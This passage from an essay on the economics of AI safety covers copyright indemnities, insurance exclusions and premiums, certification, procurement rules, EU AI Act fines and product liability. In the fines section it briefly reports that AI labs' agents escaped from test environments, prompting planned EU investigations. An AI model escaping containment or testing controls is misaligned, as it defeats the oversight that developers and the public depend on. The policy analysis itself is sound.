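Authors and publishers, like the victims of a cyberattack, are outsiders to the sale. But they can often identify the copying, they know whom to sue, and courts can award them large sums. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

Customers worried that they might be sued too, and Microsoft said it extended its copyright commitment to its Azure OpenAI service to address these concerns. By the end of 2023, Anthropic had joined Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others in offering customers protection, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. This is the clearest case of contracts changing what labs offer, and it concerned a harm to outsiders. The threat of lawsuits made that harm matter to buyers, and suppliers then competed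 to take on the risk.

The guarantee also gives customers a reason to keep safeguards on. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply if a customer disabled or ignored relevant filters or safety features. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets a similar condition for services whose safety systems customers can configure, but not for Copilots whose safety systems are fixed. The conditions may be too demanding, since Directions on Microsoft (2025) expected few customers to meet them.

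A lab could offer a similar guarantee for leaks or agents' mistakes. If a lab with a 2% annual chance of an incident promised to pay the insurer's full $5 million loss, the promise would cost it an average of $100,000 a year, or $8.33 per seat per month. For a lab with a 1% chance, the cost would be $4.17 per seat. The safer lab could sell the same guarantee for less, and the insurer could compare the two prices without judging the models.

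It can be hard to work out who caused a loss. An attacker may have fooled the model, or the insurer may have given the assistant access to files it never needed. Customers who expect full compensation also have less reason to be careful. A single flaw in a model could affect every customer at once. If 10,000 customers each lost $5 million, the lab would owe $50 billion, more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. Large customers can negotiate better terms than the published ones, but no lab could safely give all of them an unlimited guarantee.

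### Insurance for what the contract leaves out

A company can buy insurance for losses that its supplier won't cover. Until recently, many ordinary liability policies didn't mention AI, so a company might have had some cover without a separate charge. In that case, its premium didn't depend on how careful the lab that made its model was.

Insurers have begun to remove that cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion of almost any use of AI from several kinds of professional and management liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American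 regulators for permission to use such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to apply its own yet.

An AI exclusion makes the risk visible to the company using the model, though it doesn't make the model safer. The company must pay for any losses itself or buy separate cover, and the price of that cover can depend on the model. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

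In the running example, the customer is an insurer, and the company that sells it cover is its underwriter. If the customer has a 2% chance each year of a $5 million loss, the underwriter expects to pay $100,000 a year. It adds 30%, known as the loading, for its expenses, profit and the risk of a bad year, so the premium is $130,000. If a safer model halves the chance of a loss, the premium falls to $65,000. The customer saves $65,000 a year, or about $5.40 per seat per month for 1,000 seats, which is the most the discount alone can add to the model's price.

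That is more than a quarter of the $20 seat fee, so insurance could in principle support a substantially higher price for safety. The saving shrinks if the policy covers less. With a $2 million limit, the two premiums would be $52,000 and $26,000, and the saving would be about $2.20 per seat. The policyholder would still have a reason to avoid losing the uninsured $3 million, but would have to judge that part of the risk without the underwriter's help.

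The underwriter can compare claims across many customers, which no single buyer can do, but it would learn slowly. With 1,000 customers on each model, it would expect about 20 incidents a year with one model and 10 with the other. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would appear by chance in about 8% of years. By the time the underwriter had a second year of claims, both labs would probably have replaced their models several times.

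Underwriters therefore need tests as well as claims records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, links insurance for AI agents to a standard called AIUC-1. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Auditors examine the agent and the company's controls, and testers repeat the technical tests during the year.

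The seller of the agent usually pays for the certificate, so certification rewards the lab for a safer model only if the choice of model affects the result or the insurance premium. A weak model with strong filters might pass as easily as a safer model would. But AIUC-1's section on society includes safeguards against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, so a company that wants the certificate mainly to insure its own losses would also have to meet requirements that protect other people.

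Underwriters can charge customers more for using a risky supplier. In 2001, J. S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers, which sold insurance against hacking, charged customers 5% to 15% more if they used Microsoft's Windows NT. A 15% surcharge on the insurer's $130,000 premium would be $19,500, or about $1.60 per seat per month. Microsoft's sales kept growing, perhaps because few of its customers had such policies. There is little public evidence that differences in premiums have led companies to switch AI labs or labs to change their models.

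### Why catastrophes escape the premium

If a stranger uses a model to make a weapon, the insurer that bought seats isn't liable, so its own policy pays nothing. The lab might be liable, but its underwriter pays only up to the policy's limit.

Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that a lab's model will cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. With a policy limit of $50 million, the underwriter expects to pay $5,000 a year and charges $6,500 after the 30% loading. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm each year, but it would cut the lab's premium by $3,250.

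Raising the limit helps only up to the amount underwriters can pay. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay the authors. The newspaper also reported that both labs had considered using investors' money to settle claims.

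Underwriters also rely on customers having accidents at different times. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 2% chance of losing $5 million in a year, the underwriter can expect about 20 claims, or $100 million. If they all use the same model and one flaw hits them all at once, the average annual loss can be the same, but the underwriter pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in a bad one. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not one mistake by an AI supplier that led to thousands of claims.

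### Certificates and purchasing rules

A certificate can make safety affect sales even without insurance. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how to assign responsibility and assess risks. The supplier pays an outside auditor to check that it follows these procedures, so two labs with very different models can hold the same certificate.

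Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have ISO/IEC 42001 certification for at least some of their AI services. This shows that suppliers will pay for a certificate they expect buyers to request. But once every supplier on a buyer's shortlist has the certificate, it no longer distinguishes them and becomes another requirement in the security review.

A certificate based on tests of behaviour would be more useful, but contracts can make such tests harder. Under its general cloud terms, Google lets customers benchmark its services but not have a third party do it. Customers can publish the results only if they include enough detail for others to repeat the test and let Google benchmark the customers' own products. A buyer without the expertise to test a model would therefore need Google's agreement to have someone else test it.

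Regulators can also make buyers scrutinize their AI suppliers. In December 2023, the association of American state insurance regulators adopted a model bulletin, since taken up by many states, that holds insurers responsible for decisions they make with AI from outside suppliers. It expects insurers to investigate those suppliers and, where appropriate, to secure rights to audit them. Claimants aren't party to the sale of the assistant, but the insurer in the example would have to care whether it treated them unfairly, because the regulator could act against the insurer.

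In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers since January 2025 to plan how they would leave technology suppliers that support critical functions. Financial supervisors also oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI lab. The rules affect Anthropic and OpenAI mainly through their customers and the clouds that host their models.

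Another European law, the Data Act, makes it easier to leave a cloud supplier. Google's process for customers in the European Economic Area takes up to 74 days from notice to the end of migration, and can be extended. Google must help with the transfer and keep the service running. This should reduce the cost of moving data and settings, but not the cost of adapting to a new model.

Governments can go further as buyers because they can require safeguards that benefit other people. Suppose independent tests for misuse cost a lab $5 million a year. At a 30% margin, the insurer's $500,000 contract brings the lab $150,000 in profit, so the lab would rather lose the contract than pay for the tests. If a group of public bodies spent $200 million a year with the lab, it would make $60 million in profit from them. If they all insisted on the tests, the lab would pay for them, and its private customers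 and the public would benefit too.

Government requirements affect sales, but the one that led Microsoft to keep Claude out of its US government clouds protected the government's own data. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to collect acceptable-use policies and documents such as model cards from suppliers of language models. The office did this to enforce an order against "woke AI", so a supplier could comply without showing that its model resisted misuse.

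Governments can also use their purchasing power to penalise safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A lab that expects governments to punish such limits has a commercial reason to remove them, even if its other customers don't mind them.

### Fines and investigations

Laws can make a lab pay for failures that none of its customers would notice. The EU's AI Act requires labs whose most capable models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Next Web reported that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining a provider up to 3% of global turnover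 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion for a lab with yearly turnover of $47 billion, which was Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. The $24 million-a-year safety programme in an earlier example would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of that fine by 1.7 percentage points. Unlike an insurance discount, this incentive doesn't depend on whether any customer was harmed. But the maximum fine doesn't grow with the damage, so it would equal about 0.14% of the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

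The first serious test of the Act may come soon. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after the labs' agents escaped from test environments. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, a lab could avoid a fine under the Act for a dangerous experiment that harms outsiders, though it could still face a large one for a dangerous product.

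California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is milder. It requires large frontier labs to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, far less than the safety programme costs. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but requires labs to report incidents within 72 hours. Its fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

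The American laws may matter more for the information they give buyers than for their fines. When a lab must follow what it publishes, buyers have more reason to believe its framework. But California mostly lets labs decide what to promise, and promises are riskier to make when the state can enforce them. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The company gave other reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law contributed.

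There is better evidence that the laws have changed what labs publish, such as OpenAI's governance framework. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A signature is weak evidence about how a lab tests its models, but xAI's is notable because the company had shown less interest than its rivals in published safety commitments.

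### What a common minimum does to the careful lab

If buyers can't see a safeguard that costs $2 per seat, a lab that adds it has to charge more than its rival or earn less. A law that requires both labs to add it removes this disadvantage. In the two-lab game, requiring both labs to run tests also removes the temptation to skip them, since neither lab can gain by releasing first. In Tsoy's model, a stricter requirement never reduces total safety if the regulator enforces it perfectly.

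The result is different when buyers can see the safeguard and some of them already pay for it. In the earlier example with two labs, full safety cost $2 per seat and buyers valued it at $0 to $7. Suppose a law makes the less safe lab do half the missing work, which costs $1 and provides half the benefit. The most any buyer would pay for the remaining difference falls to $3.50.

| | Before the law | With the minimum |
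|---|---|---|
| Safer lab's price | $26.00 | $24.00 |
| Safer lab's profit per seat | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Other lab's price | $23.00 | $22.50 |
| Other lab's profit per seat | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Safer lab's share of buyers | 57% | 57% |

The less safe product improves, and both products get cheaper because the labs differ less. Customers and outsiders gain, but the careful lab loses half its profit per seat. In this example, a minimum that closed the whole gap would eliminate that profit. So a law can make the market safer while weakening safety as a reason to choose one lab over another.

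A careful lab has reason to welcome such a law for safeguards against misuse. Buyers pay little for these safeguards, so the lab has little price premium to lose, and the law would remove its cost disadvantage. For reliability and data security, the lab may prefer to keep its lead. Even under such a law, it can keep some advantage by passing the required tests sooner or more cheaply than its rivals, or by exceeding the requirements in ways that buyers can see.

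### Making labs liable

Unlike a fixed minimum, liability makes a lab pay according to the harm it causes. Victims can also claim compensation even if they never bought the product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software and AI. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and it can't use a contract to avoid claims from injured people. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so a lab might have to pay if its model causes another company's application to fail.

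The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not a company's lost business. The insurer couldn't use it to recover its $5 million, though a person injured by a faulty agent might have a claim. The victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume some of this when the technology makes it too hard to prove. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers.

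Ordinary liability fails for the largest disasters because a bankrupt lab can't pay the damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests that when a lab causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk it took. He would also require labs to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their precautions before anything goes wrong.

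Suppose a model's failure does $10 million of damage, and the court finds that such a failure had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The lab would pay $10 million to the victims plus about $1 billion for the risk of catastrophe. A lab that expected such a bill would have a strong reason to prevent even small failures of this kind, whatever its customers thought.

The amount would depend heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the court used one in 10,000 instead, the extra damages would fall to $100 million. The method also works only if a smaller accident happens first and a court can trace it to the lab.
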